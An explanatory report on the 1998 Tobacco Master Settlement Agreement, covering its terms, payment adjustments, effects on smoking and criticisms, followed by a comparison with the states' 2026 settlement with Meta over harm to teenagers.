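# The 1998 Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement as a precedent for AI liability litigation

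## How did the states win the 1998 tobacco settlement, and what did it require?

The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) is a contract that the four largest US cigarette makers signed on November 23, 1998 with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. The companies (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to keep paying after that, and to give up much of their advertising. In exchange, the governments dropped their lawsuits. State attorneys general have since modeled suits against other industries on the case. They have sued social media companies, including Meta, which settled in August 2026 for up to $17.1 billion, and are now suing the makers of AI chatbots.

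A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue on the state's behalf when it has lost money and can also sue on behalf of its residents. The tobacco cases used both powers. In a recoupment claim, a state asks a company to repay public spending that the company's product caused, such as bills under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In a consumer protection claim, a state alleges unfair or deceptive business practices under its own statutes, which usually set a penalty for each violation.

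### Why smokers lost and the states did not

Between the mid-1950s and 1994, smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against the cigarette companies. Only two claims succeeded at trial, and appeals courts reversed both verdicts. The companies disputed the evidence that smoking caused disease. They also argued that smokers had chosen the risk, and jurors could accept this argument even if they doubted the first.

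In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco industry for the money the state had spent treating smokers' illnesses. The industry could not defend itself by arguing that smokers were responsible for their own illnesses, because the plaintiff was the state and Medicaid had to pay for treatment whatever choices the patient had made. Moore summarized the case as "you caused the health crisis; you pay for it." According to *Tobacco* (Hering 2018), a chapter in a handbook on attorneys general, the complaint also alleged that the industry was a cartel that knew nicotine was addictive, could have made a safer cigarette but did not, aimed its advertising at minors and other vulnerable groups, and enriched itself unjustly by leaving Medicaid with the bill.

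Minnesota sued that August, jointly with its largest private insurer, and added claims of consumer fraud and an antitrust conspiracy to suppress research. Other states followed with racketeering and unfair competition claims. Florida and Massachusetts sued under statutes written to let the state recover health care costs, which suggests that their lawyers did not think they could safely rely on older law. By the summer of 1997, forty states had sued. The recoupment theory led to a settlement, but none of the states' cases reached a verdict.

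To prove what the industry knew, the states needed evidence from inside it, which earlier plaintiffs had mostly lacked. In the month Mississippi filed, documents leaked from Brown & Williamson reached the press, including one from 1963 in which the company's general counsel wrote that nicotine was addictive. Congressional hearings the same year exposed more. Greenwold (2019), in *Lessons from the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement of 1998*, dates the states' "massive documentary evidence" to 1996, the year Liggett, a smaller manufacturer, also broke with the rest of the industry and began to settle. Court orders made more documents available. An Oklahoma judge made the companies re-examine which documents they could withhold as confidential dealings with their lawyers, and the companies withdrew some of those claims. The documents supported the fraud counts and made it harder to argue that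 smokers had known what they were choosing.

### The national deal of 1997

On June 20, 1997, the companies and a group of attorneys general announced a "global settlement." The companies would pay about $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept new limits on advertising and some regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, as Hering describes it, the plan would have ended the state suits, barred class actions, ruled out punitive damages for past conduct, and capped the industry's payments on individual claims at $5 billion a year.

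The attorneys general had no power to grant most of that. An attorney general can give up the state's own claims and claims brought in the public's name, but not the separate claim of a smoker with lung cancer. Banning class actions or punitive damages for everyone meant changing the law that courts in all fifty states applied. Only Congress could do that in one step, because its statutes override state law, so the deal went to Congress as a proposal for legislation.

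Senator John McCain's bill raised the companies' payments from the $368.5 billion they had offered to $516 billion, and removed the protection from lawsuits they had sought in return. The bill failed in 1998. Meanwhile, Mississippi reached its own settlement in July 1997, and Florida, Texas and Minnesota followed within about a year. The four settlements totaled more than $35 billion.

The November 1998 agreement with the remaining states did not need an act of Congress because it granted the companies only what the attorneys general had the legal authority to grant. The sum was smaller, and the FDA did not gain authority over tobacco until a 2009 statute. Smokers could still sue the companies.

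### What each side gave up

In the Idaho Attorney General's public copy of the *Master Settlement Agreement* (2018), the states release all civil claims over past conduct connected with tobacco products, except certain tax and licensing claims. For future conduct, they release only claims for money arising from the use of, or exposure to, products made in the ordinary course of business. A state therefore gives up claims for future Medicaid bills but can still ask a court to halt a new deceptive campaign. The release also covers cities, counties and people suing on behalf of the general public, as far as the attorneys general had power to bind them, but not people seeking "private or individual relief for separate and distinct injuries." The companies denied every allegation of wrongdoing.

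The headline figure of $206 billion is a sum of seven streams of money, before adjustments for inflation or sales.

| Payment | Years | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Initial payments | to January 2003 | 12.74 |
| Annual payments, net of the four earlier settlements | 2000–2025 | 183.18 |
| Strategic contribution payments | 2008–2017 | 8.61 |
| Public education on smoking | 1999–2003 | 1.45 |
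| Running costs of a new foundation | ten years from 1999 | 0.25 |
| States' enforcement fund | 1999 | 0.05 |
| National Association of Attorneys General | ten years from 1998 | 0.0015 |
| **Total** | | **206.28** |

The payments are conventionally reported as a 25-year total, but they continue every year "in perpetuity," with an annual base of $9 billion since 2018. Each state receives a fixed percentage, roughly in line with its number of Medicaid recipients, and may spend the money on anything.

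Most of the injunctive relief, the terms requiring the companies to change their conduct, concerned marketing. The companies may not target anyone under 18. They had to take down their billboards and transit advertisements within 150 days, though shops may still hang outdoor signs of up to 14 square feet. If a billboard lease had not expired, the state could use the space for anti-smoking advertising at the company's expense. The companies also gave up cartoons, branded clothing, paid placement in films and video games, and brand sponsorship of concerts and team sports. Each company may still have one brand sponsorship a year. The agreement's definition of a cartoon includes Joe Camel by name but exempts any drawing already on a cigarette pack in July 1998.

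The agreement also restricts what companies can do in politics and research. A company that signed may not oppose eight listed kinds of state or local law on youth access, such as limits on vending machines, but it is free to oppose tobacco taxes. It may not support federal legislation that would override a state's rights under the agreement, or agree with a competitor to suppress research on smoking and health.

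The settlement required the companies to close three joint bodies: the Tobacco Institute (the industry's lobbying arm), the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The Tobacco Institute had 180 days from court approval to wind up its work, could make no further public statements about tobacco outside litigation, and had to give its unprivileged papers to New York State. The companies can never re-create the Council for Tobacco Research, but they may re-create the other two under closer oversight, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*. A new trade association may not have officers who work for a member company or lawyers who represent one. For its first seven years, state antitrust officials may inspect its records if they have reason to suspect a violation.

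The companies also had to pay for a website with a searchable index of the documents they had turned over in the state suits and other listed cases. Until June 30, 2010, they had to add any documents they turned over in new suits over smoking and health. They could withhold trade secrets and legally privileged documents. The University of California at San Francisco now keeps the collection permanently.

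The new foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, runs national campaigns against youth smoking. The settlement bars it from lobbying and from using the public education fund for the "vilification" of any person or company.

A court in each state entered the terms as a consent judgment (called a "consent decree" in the agreement), which is a settlement the court can enforce as its own order. Each attorney general enforces the agreement in their own state, and courts have sometimes interpreted it differently. When R.J. Reynolds left signs up around NASCAR tracks, courts in California and Arizona applied the time limits to each race separately, while a New York court let the signs stay up all season. Hering also describes a California ruling that "targeting" youth requires intent. The court found intent because R.J. Reynolds knew to a substantial certainty that its magazine advertisements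 reached teenagers as much as young adults. In 2013 a Vermont court fined R.J. Reynolds $8.3 million for health claims about its Eclipse cigarette, under both the agreement and the state's consumer fraud law.

### How the payments rise and fall

Nobody actually pays the base amounts. An independent auditor first raises each annual payment for inflation. The rule in the California Attorney General's *Tobacco Manufacturers*, which reproduces the relevant exhibit, is 3% or the rise in consumer prices, whichever is greater. Then comes the volume adjustment, which ties the payment to the number of cigarettes the original four companies (or their successors) shipped in the previous year. Exhibit E of R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), the company's own posted copy, gives the formula for a year in which shipments are below the 1997 level of 475.656 billion cigarettes:

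reduction = payment × 0.98 × (1 − cigarettes shipped ÷ 475.656 billion)

If shipments halved to 237.828 billion cigarettes, a $9 billion payment would fall by $9 billion × 0.98 × 0.5, or $4.41 billion, and the companies would owe $4.59 billion before inflation. At the minimum inflation adjustment of 3% a year, the payment would take about 23 years to return to $9 billion.

If the companies sell fewer cigarettes but earn more from them, for instance by raising prices, they must pay back up to a quarter of their operating income above an inflation-adjusted 1996 baseline of $7.195 billion. If their income were $2 billion above the baseline, this would add as much as $500 million to the payment, raising it from $4.59 billion to $5.09 billion. Without that addition, the next deduction, 11.07% for the four states that settled early, leaves $4.08 billion for the settling states to divide.

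The arrangement gives the states a financial interest in continued smoking, since they lose money with every lost sale. According to Hering, they had recovered more than $126 billion by 2018. The payments scheduled through the end of 2017 came to about $140 billion, before any increase for inflation.

### Manufacturers that did not sign

The payments raised the signatories' costs, so a company that hadn't signed, called a nonparticipating manufacturer (NPM), could undercut them. The states also had reason to worry, because their income depended on the signatories' sales and because a small firm might take its profits and disappear before anyone could sue it.

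One answer was to make joining attractive to small manufacturers. Those that signed early pay only on sales above their 1998 market share, or above 125% of their 1997 share if that is higher. More than 45 companies have joined in all, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

The harsher measure was the NPM adjustment, which can reduce the states' payments when the participating manufacturers lose market share. The calculation takes those manufacturers' combined share in 1997, subtracts two percentage points as a margin, and then subtracts their share in the latest year. If they held 97% in 1997 and hold 90% now, the market share loss is 95 minus 90, or five points. The contract triples that figure, so the cut is 15%, or $612 million of the $4.08 billion above. Once the loss passes 16⅔ points, the cut grows more slowly, and it reaches 100% only if the manufacturers'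 share falls to zero.

The states' payments are cut only if an economic consulting firm acceptable to both sides finds that the agreement's burdens were a significant factor in the signatories' lost market share, and only if the signatories shipped no more cigarettes than they did in 1997. Even then, a state avoids the cut entirely if it had a law in force all year that neutralized the cost advantage of non-participating manufacturers (NPMs) and it "diligently enforced" that law. That state's portion of the cut moves to the states that did not meet both requirements.

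That reallocation can take most or all of a state's payment for the year. For example, a state entitled to 2% of the payments would receive about $82 million, and its ordinary share of the $612 million cut would be $12 million. But if it is among the states that failed the test, and those states together account for only 20% of the payments, they must absorb the whole $612 million. Its share of the cut then rises to $61 million, three-quarters of its payment. If those states account for 15% or less, it loses the whole payment. Every settling state passed a qualifying law.

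The agreement includes a model statute as an exhibit. Under it, a nonparticipating manufacturer (NPM) must either join the agreement or pay into an escrow account for each cigarette it sells in the state. Since 2007 the rate has been about 1.9 cents a cigarette, or 38 cents a pack, before adjusting for inflation. The manufacturer owns the money, collects the interest, and gets the deposit back after 25 years unless the state has won a judgment or settlement over health care costs. After two knowing violations, a court can ban the company from selling in the state.

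Rivals attacked these laws as protection for the signatories, but by 2018 courts had rejected that charge in every decided case. The laws' practical weaknesses were a bigger problem. As Hering explains, an NPM could sell for up to 16 months before a state could sue, and many NPMs were foreign firms that were hard to serve with legal papers. States responded by publishing directories of compliant brands and banning tax stamps on unlisted brands. The original statute also let an NPM reclaim whatever it had deposited beyond the state's share of a hypothetical national payment. Missouri's share is slightly over 2%, so a firm that sold nearly all its cigarettes there could take back almost 98% of its deposit. All but one state had closed that loophole by 2018.

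Disputes over the adjustment have continued. In the Nebraska Attorney General's *2018 Through 2022 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement* (2020), parties to the MSA settled their disputes over 2018 and 2019 and those they expected over 2020 through 2022.

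## What did the tobacco settlement achieve, and where did it fall short?

The tobacco companies passed the cost of the settlement on to smokers almost immediately, raising the price of a pack by 45 cents in November 1998, from an average of about $2. That increase accounts for most of the fall in smoking that researchers attribute to the agreement. The limits on advertising had a weaker effect, and the states spent little of their settlement money on preventing smoking.

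### Effects on smoking

In *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, Cutler, Gruber and colleagues (2000) estimated the effect using only a year of sales data. Earlier research suggested that people buy about 4% fewer cigarettes when the price rises by 10%. The 45-cent increase raised prices by roughly 20%, so sales should have fallen by about 8%, but in 1999 they fell by about 6.5%. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (2003) also reported that higher prices had reduced consumption by less than expected.

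Cutler and colleagues forecast that the settlement would make smoking 11% lower in 2003 and 13% lower in 2025 than it would otherwise have been. The forecast includes a 5% drop from settlement-funded anti-smoking advertising. They based the 5% figure on the years 1967 to 1971, when American broadcasters had to run anti-smoking messages in proportion to cigarette commercials. They assumed that the settlement's limits on tobacco advertising would have no effect, because billboards and transit advertisements made up only 6.3% of the industry's advertising spending in 1996 and the companies could spend that money elsewhere.

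Survey data later gave similar results. *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) modeled people's decisions to smoke, using a national sample from 1990 to 2002. It found that by 2002 the settlements had reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5% among people aged 21 to 64. Price explained most of this, though other policies had some influence on younger smokers. The result for older people is surprising because *The Effects of Increases in Cigarette Prices on Cigarette Consumption Among Smokers* (2015) found almost no response to price among smokers aged 51 and older, though that paper studied how much smokers smoke rather than whether people smoke at all.

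The total fall in smoking since 1998 is much larger than any of these estimates. According to NAAG's web page *The Master Settlement Agreement*, US cigarette consumption dropped by more than 50% between 1998 and 2019. Consumption had fallen by about 1.2% a year over the two decades before the settlement, although it leveled off after 1994. If the old rate had resumed, consumption would have fallen 22% by 2019 without the settlement. A further 13% reduction from the settlement brings the total to about 32%. The rest must have other causes, such as higher cigarette taxes and laws against smoking in restaurants and other public places.

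The litigation may have caused some of the tax increases. Average cigarette taxes rose by nearly 90% between 1998 and 2002. Trogdon and Sloan (2006), in *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement*, compared states over time and concluded that the lawsuits had added about 10 cents a pack to taxes in 2002. The later increases were far bigger. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, count 45 states that raised their cigarette taxes between 1998 and 2008, 20 by $1 a pack or more. They put the cost of the settlement payments at about 40 cents a pack.

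Smoking fell fastest among young people. NAAG's figures show regular smoking by high school students dropping from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. Hering cites a different annual survey, in which smoking had fallen by 91% among eighth graders and 74% among twelfth graders since 1996–97. Youth smoking had climbed steeply earlier in the 1990s, so both comparisons start from a peak and make the settlement look more effective than a longer series would.

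The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, updated in May 2026, reports that nearly 10% of adults, or more than 26 million people, smoke. About 2.25 million young people use a tobacco product. More than 1.6 million of them use e-cigarettes, which reached the US market years after the agreement.

Even a modest reduction in smoking has large benefits. Cutler and colleagues, who had worked for Massachusetts as experts on its Medicaid costs, estimated that the settlement would lead to 45,000 fewer adult smokers and 13,000 fewer young smokers in that state alone. Someone who quits at 40 gains five or six years of life. By 2025, the state's residents would gain about 550,000 years of life, worth perhaps $60 billion. Savings to Medicaid, the program at the center of the lawsuits, came to only about $0.1 billion.

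The $60 billion is a net gain only if smokers had not properly weighed the risks. Someone who knowingly accepts a shorter life for the pleasure of smoking is worse off when a higher price makes them stop. Cutler and colleagues thought this a poor description of most smokers, many of whom start as teenagers and underestimate addiction. They added that even if it were partly true and the benefit were 60% smaller, the remaining $24 billion would be about six times what the state was due to receive.

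### Where the advertising went

The settlement banned billboards but allowed cigarette advertising in magazines as long as the companies did not target anyone under 18. *The master settlement agreement with the tobacco industry and cigarette advertising* (King and Siegel, 2001) examined the effect of this condition by tracking 15 cigarette brands in 38 national magazines from 1995 to 2000. It calculated each brand's "reach," the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had at least one opportunity to see an advertisement.

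King (2002) told a Senate subcommittee that two years after the settlement, magazine advertisements for 11 of the 15 brands studied still reached more than two-thirds of young people. Marlboro, Newport and Camel, the most popular brands among young smokers, reached more than 80% on average, or 18.4 million people. Advertising spending for the 15 brands in these magazines rose by 33% in 1999. Philip Morris stopped advertising in magazines with many young readers in September 2000, but King estimated that Marlboro would still have reached 57% of the age group under a full year of that policy. The study measured opportunities to see advertisements, so it cannot show how many teenagers started smoking because of them.

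Enforcement narrowed the gap. The California suit over magazines ended with specific limits on R.J. Reynolds' advertising. In 2004 three states made another manufacturer end a hip-hop campaign for Kool cigarettes, and in 2006 about forty states got R.J. Reynolds to restrict its marketing of cigarettes with sweet and alcohol-themed flavors. By 2005 the industry's magazine spending had fallen to about an eighth of its 1998 level. Total marketing spending had risen by more than 60%, as figures that Viscusi and Hersch take from the Federal Trade Commission show:

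| Millions of 2005 dollars | 1998 | 2005 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price discounts and promotional allowances | 3,449 | 10,624 |
| Free packs and gifts with a purchase | 1,864 | 733 |
| Coupons | 748 | 870 |
| Specialty items | 426 | 231 |
| Outdoor and transit advertising | 401 | 10 |
| In-store advertising | 348 | 182 |
| Magazines | 337 | 45 |
| Other | 420 | 288 |
| **Total** | **7,994** | **12,981** |

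The first three rows are mostly price cuts. Without them, spending fell from $1.9 billion to about $750 million, so advertising in the ordinary sense shrank by around 60%. Viscusi and Hersch therefore call it misleading to cite the rising total as proof that the limits failed, as critics often do. But the discounts also worked against the higher price, which had reduced smoking more than any other part of the settlement. The companies now spend more than $8.6 billion a year on marketing cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, nearly 12 times what the states spend on prevention, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

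### What the states did with the money

By the end of 2025 the companies had paid $171.2 billion under the MSA, or $208.4 billion including payments to the four states that settled early, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The MSA total is about $33 billion less than the contract scheduled for the states through 2025, even though that schedule did not count inflation. Falling sales explain much of the shortfall. The companies have also withheld money in disputes over the nonparticipating manufacturer (NPM) adjustment. In 2013 arbitrators found that six of the 15 states they reviewed had not diligently enforced their escrow laws in 2003.

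The failed 1997 plan would have reserved a third of the money for fighting teenage smoking. The MSA reserved none of the states' share, and legislatures used it like any other revenue. Between 2000 and 2005 the states allocated about $56 billion, including money borrowed against future payments. Health programs received 30% and budget shortfalls 23%. Tobacco control received 3.5%, slightly less than tobacco growers and economic development in tobacco regions received together. Tennessee put all its money into general revenue, and Kentucky set aside half of its money to help tobacco farmers.

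In fiscal year 2026 the states will spend $728.6 million on preventing smoking and helping people quit, which is 22% of the $3.3 billion the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine meets its recommended level, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of theirs. Prevention spending equals about 10% of the states' settlement payments, which total about $7 billion according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. The group usually gives a share of 3.4% because it compares prevention spending with the states' entire tobacco revenue of $21.7 billion, two-thirds of which comes from tobacco taxes.

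The settlement led most states to start tobacco prevention programs. Only three states spent anything on prevention before 1999, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. Spending reached $749.7 million in 2002, fell to $456.7 million in 2012, and has since recovered to nearly its 2002 level, though inflation means the money buys much less. Viscusi and Hersch review research that links state tobacco control programs to lower cigarette sales. They also point out that some of the money might be better spent on schools or roads, and that elected legislatures normally make such choices.

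Many states sold investors the right to part of their future settlement payments in exchange for immediate cash, mainly to cover budget deficits. Fifteen states raised $16 billion from these tobacco bonds between 2000 and 2005, led by New York with $4.2 billion. States cannot spend the money they owe bondholders on tobacco prevention. Cathy Callaway of the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network called the result "incredibly disappointing" in Truthout's *Investors Haul in Nearly Half the Tobacco Settlement Cash*.

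The bonds also gave states a direct stake in the companies' finances. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion in a class action over "light" cigarettes, and the company had to post a $12 billion guarantee before it could appeal. Investors feared the company would miss its next settlement payment, and tobacco bonds lost 20% of their value. California canceled a planned bond sale, and New York went ahead with its own only after promising to cover any shortfall from its general revenue. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

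Even without bonds, the volume adjustment gives a state a financial reason to want smoking to continue. This incentive is limited because the adjustment uses national sales, so a state with a 2% share of the payments loses less than a cent for each pack its residents stop buying. It loses much more in cigarette tax. The tax increases after 1998 suggest that neither loss kept states from discouraging smoking, although higher taxes also raise money. The states collectively have a much stronger interest in protecting the payments, which is clearest in how they treated companies outside the agreement.

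### Was it a tax, and did it create a cartel?

Damages normally compensate for past harm, but the MSA payments depend on future cigarette sales, so Viscusi and Hersch describe them as a sales tax that smokers mostly pay. A company's sales during the years of alleged deception do not affect what it owes per pack. A new manufacturer with no past misconduct must also pay, through the escrow laws if it stays outside the agreement, and so must the maker of a cigarette that causes no disease. The people whom the companies allegedly deceived bear most of the cost. In *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement*, a study for Congress of the earlier national deal, Gravelle (1998) described tobacco taxes as regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poorer people.

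Viscusi disputes that smoking lost the states money. He counted 58 cents in medical costs for each pack sold in 1995, but also savings of $1.26 on pensions and 24 cents on nursing homes, because smokers die younger. After subtracting other costs and lost taxes, he estimated that each pack saved the public 32 cents. Mississippi's lawyers called such arguments "utterly repugnant to a civilized society," and a judge there barred the companies from making them. The ruling kept the companies from offsetting their liability with savings from the early deaths they caused, but it also let the state claim its gross medical costs even if smoking had not cost it money overall.

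The states' shares of the money did not closely match their shares of medical costs either. By Viscusi and Hersch's estimates, New York had 15.2% of the settling states' smoking-related medical costs and California 8.6%, yet each received about 13% of the payments. Alabama, which never sued, received a slightly larger share of the payments than its share of the costs.

Supporters of the settlement can accept much of this. NAAG lists higher cigarette prices first among the ways the agreement reduces smoking, and Cutler and colleagues treat the price rise as its main benefit. The harder objection is that attorneys general imposed what amounts to a tax without a vote in any legislature. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, makes this argument in its *Challenge to the State Attorney General-Tobacco Cartel*, and adds that states such as Alabama had little choice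 but to join because their smokers would pay the higher price either way. Legislatures did pass the escrow laws, but a state that refused risked losing its payments.

Those laws are the basis of the cartel charge. If every manufacturer faces a similar cost per pack, the large companies can raise prices without fear that a newcomer will undercut them. The states reply that a company should not profit from staying outside the settlement. In response, the Institute cites a confidential 2003 memo in which Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, told his colleagues that all states had an interest in reducing nonparticipating manufacturers' sales "in every state." The motive there is to protect revenue, whatever the effect on health.

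The market data give the cartel charge only limited support. *Public policy and market competition*, a study of cigarette prices after the settlement, could not rule out collusion among the companies, but it did not establish collusion either, and its result assumes that the companies had perfect foresight. Viscusi and Hersch found that the usual index of market concentration barely changed, from 3,327 in 1998 to 3,336 in 2005. The original four companies' combined share fell from about 97% to 86%, even though R.J. Reynolds had absorbed Brown & Williamson.

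In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris*, cigarette wholesalers claimed that the settlement's payment rules kept prices high by penalizing any company that increased its output. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed that the complaint described an antitrust violation. It also held that the antitrust immunity for state policies did not protect the companies, because the states did not supervise cigarette prices or production. The wholesalers still lost, because a separate doctrine protects efforts to influence government, and the court held that it covers settling a lawsuit with a state. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the wholesalers were right about the economic effect of the payment rules.

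Other appeals courts accepted the state-policy immunity that the Philadelphia court had refused, and in 2003 the Philadelphia court itself expressed doubts about its earlier reasoning. The Competitive Enterprise Institute sued in 2005, arguing that the Constitution bars states from making a compact with one another without the consent of Congress. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2010, in *S&M Brands v. Caldwell*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

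### The lawyers' fees

Most states hired private law firms and promised them a share of any recovery. The firms took on the cost and risk of suing an industry that had almost never lost, but their fees caused a lasting dispute. According to Viscusi and Hersch, lawyers for Florida received $3.43 billion, those for Texas $3.3 billion and those for Mississippi $1.43 billion. Lawyers for Ohio received $265 million and those for Missouri $111 million. A partial count of the fees by the US Chamber of Commerce in 2001 reached $11 billion, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute puts the total at $13 billion, in addition to the payments to the states.

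Attorneys general had awarded the contracts without competitive bidding and with little oversight, which allowed them to favor political allies. The fees also bore little relation to each state's contribution to the result. Mississippi filed first and had prepared for trial, but later states could reuse its legal theory and the documents others had obtained, so firms that joined late took much less risk. Viscusi and Hersch add that the fees gave plaintiffs' lawyers the means to finance more suits.

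### What the settlement left to others

Individual smokers kept their right to sue, and after 1998 they began to win. Viscusi and Hersch suggest that the public documents made cases cheaper to bring and that the size of the settlement got jurors used to sums in the billions. The largest awards were later reduced or overturned. In 2002 a California jury awarded one smoker $28 billion in punitive damages, which a second jury reduced to $13.8 million. A $145 billion verdict for a class of Florida smokers was overturned on appeal, but the findings of wrongdoing stood, and thousands of individuals could use them in their own cases.

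The settlement also left the companies free to deny wrongdoing. In 1999, the federal government challenged that denial in a racketeering suit. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them surrender past profits, so her order instead banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and required the companies to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television in 2017.

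Regulating the cigarette itself required an act of Congress. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA power over the contents and labeling of cigarettes. It banned flavors such as clove, but not menthol, and required larger warnings on packs. The companies challenged the law's new advertising limits as violations of free speech. In 2010 a federal judge struck down a ban on color in cigarette marketing but upheld the larger warnings. NAAG notes that the companies cannot raise constitutional defenses against the MSA's limits, which they accepted by contract.

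## How closely did the states' case against Meta follow the tobacco model?

The attorneys general who sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took their method from the tobacco cases but made a different main legal claim. They investigated jointly, built the case on the company's own research, and settled for nearly every state at once. They sued under consumer protection and children's privacy laws, rather than seeking repayment of medical bills as the states had in the tobacco cases. The settlement also changes how the product works for teenagers, whereas the tobacco agreement did not change the cigarette itself.

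### The suits of October 2023

In May 2021, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook to drop a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. That year, the Wall Street Journal cited leaked research in reporting that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls'. A national investigation followed, and on October 24, 2023, a group of states sued Meta in federal court in California. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the suit involved 29 states and that nine more attorneys general sued in their own states.

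*Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) divides the allegations into three groups. The states alleged that Meta deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, acted unfairly by building features that "induce compulsive use" in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids. Meta disputed all the allegations.

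The leaked research played roughly the same role in this case as the Brown & Williamson papers had in 1994. It gave the states grounds to investigate, and the lawsuit then gave them the power to demand more documents. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states relied heavily on internal research and communications they obtained from Meta in the litigation.

State officials themselves drew the comparison with tobacco. The Alaska Department of Law's *Acting Alaska Attorney General Cori Mills Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement* (2026) ranks the deal among the largest state consumer protection settlements "outside the Big Tobacco settlements of the 1990s." Minnesota has a more direct link, because its attorney general, Keith Ellison, had already sued the e-cigarette maker Juul for marketing to young people and had given the state's opening statement at trial himself.

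Suing under consumer protection law made the case simpler in one respect. A state seeking penalties has to prove that the company broke the statute and how often, whereas Mississippi would have had to prove how much smoking cost its Medicaid program. The tobacco companies' argument that early deaths saved the public money would have been irrelevant. But a penalty for each violation, multiplied by millions of users, produces totals with no clear relation to the harm. Meta told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely or impossible. Calvert cites an estimate that the four states that went to trial were seeking about $200 billion.

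### How the states got past Section 230

Tobacco companies had no equivalent of Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If the states had sued over harmful posts, Meta could have answered that its users wrote them. The states instead attacked Meta's product design, business practices and alleged misstatements (Fortune, 2026). Sending a notification at 2 a.m. is Meta's own conduct, whatever the post behind it contains, and so is publicly assuring users that the product is safe. California's lawyer told the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm.

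Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let many of the claims go to trial on this basis, and a Massachusetts court had accepted a similar theory. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, a discussion moderated by Hendrix (2026) the day after the deal, the law professor Matthew Lawrence said this uncertainty was a good reason for the states to settle, since Meta might have won everything back on appeal.

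### Two verdicts and a short trial

Meta had lost twice in court by the time the states' trial began. In New Mexico, which sued separately, a jury ordered it to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, according to News From The States. In August 2026 the court ordered another $567 million for a fund to address harm to young people, which brought the total to $942 million. Meta also lost a negligence case in California in the spring. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat had all settled similar suits and that thousands more were pending.

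The states' trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, with claims from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. It was a bellwether trial, an early test of a few cases from a large group. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety. The parties announced a settlement on August 26, when Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun testifying and Mark Zuckerberg had yet to appear. The parties had been negotiating for more than two years, according to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The jury never reached a verdict, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

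The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, matching the 51 attorneys general in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Some accounts say 52. The digital rights group EFF (2026) includes Guam, which the states' own lists omit. Calvert reported by September 4 that Gonzalez Rogers had approved the deal. States outside the federal suit need their own consent judgments before Meta pays them.

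The reported sums also vary. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, gives a range of $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion, while other accounts put the minimum at $12.1 billion. Meta pays in installments over ten years, and how much it pays above the minimum depends on what its rivals do. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the $18 billion figure in headlines includes a separate Texas settlement of more than $1 billion.

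New Mexico stayed out of the multistate deal and kept its own judgment, which its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers stronger, according to Fortune (2026). Florida also stayed out, although it had helped lead the original investigation.

### What Meta agreed to change

Users aged 13 to 17 get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with prompts to pause. Videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count toward the limit. From midnight to 6 a.m., teenagers can use only messaging on both apps, and Meta may not send them push notifications during school hours. Meta must hide the number of likes on their posts by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. A parent who links an account to the teenager's can relax the daily limit, although several attorneys general describe it as a "hard cap."

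These terms depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Within a year, it must estimate or otherwise check the age of every user in the settling states, including adults. Methods licensed from outside vendors may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17 for adults. Meta's own methods have looser limits at first. The settlement doesn't limit how often adults may be mistaken for teenagers, but those adults can appeal. Anyone whose age has not been checked within 14 days of opening an account gets the teenage version.

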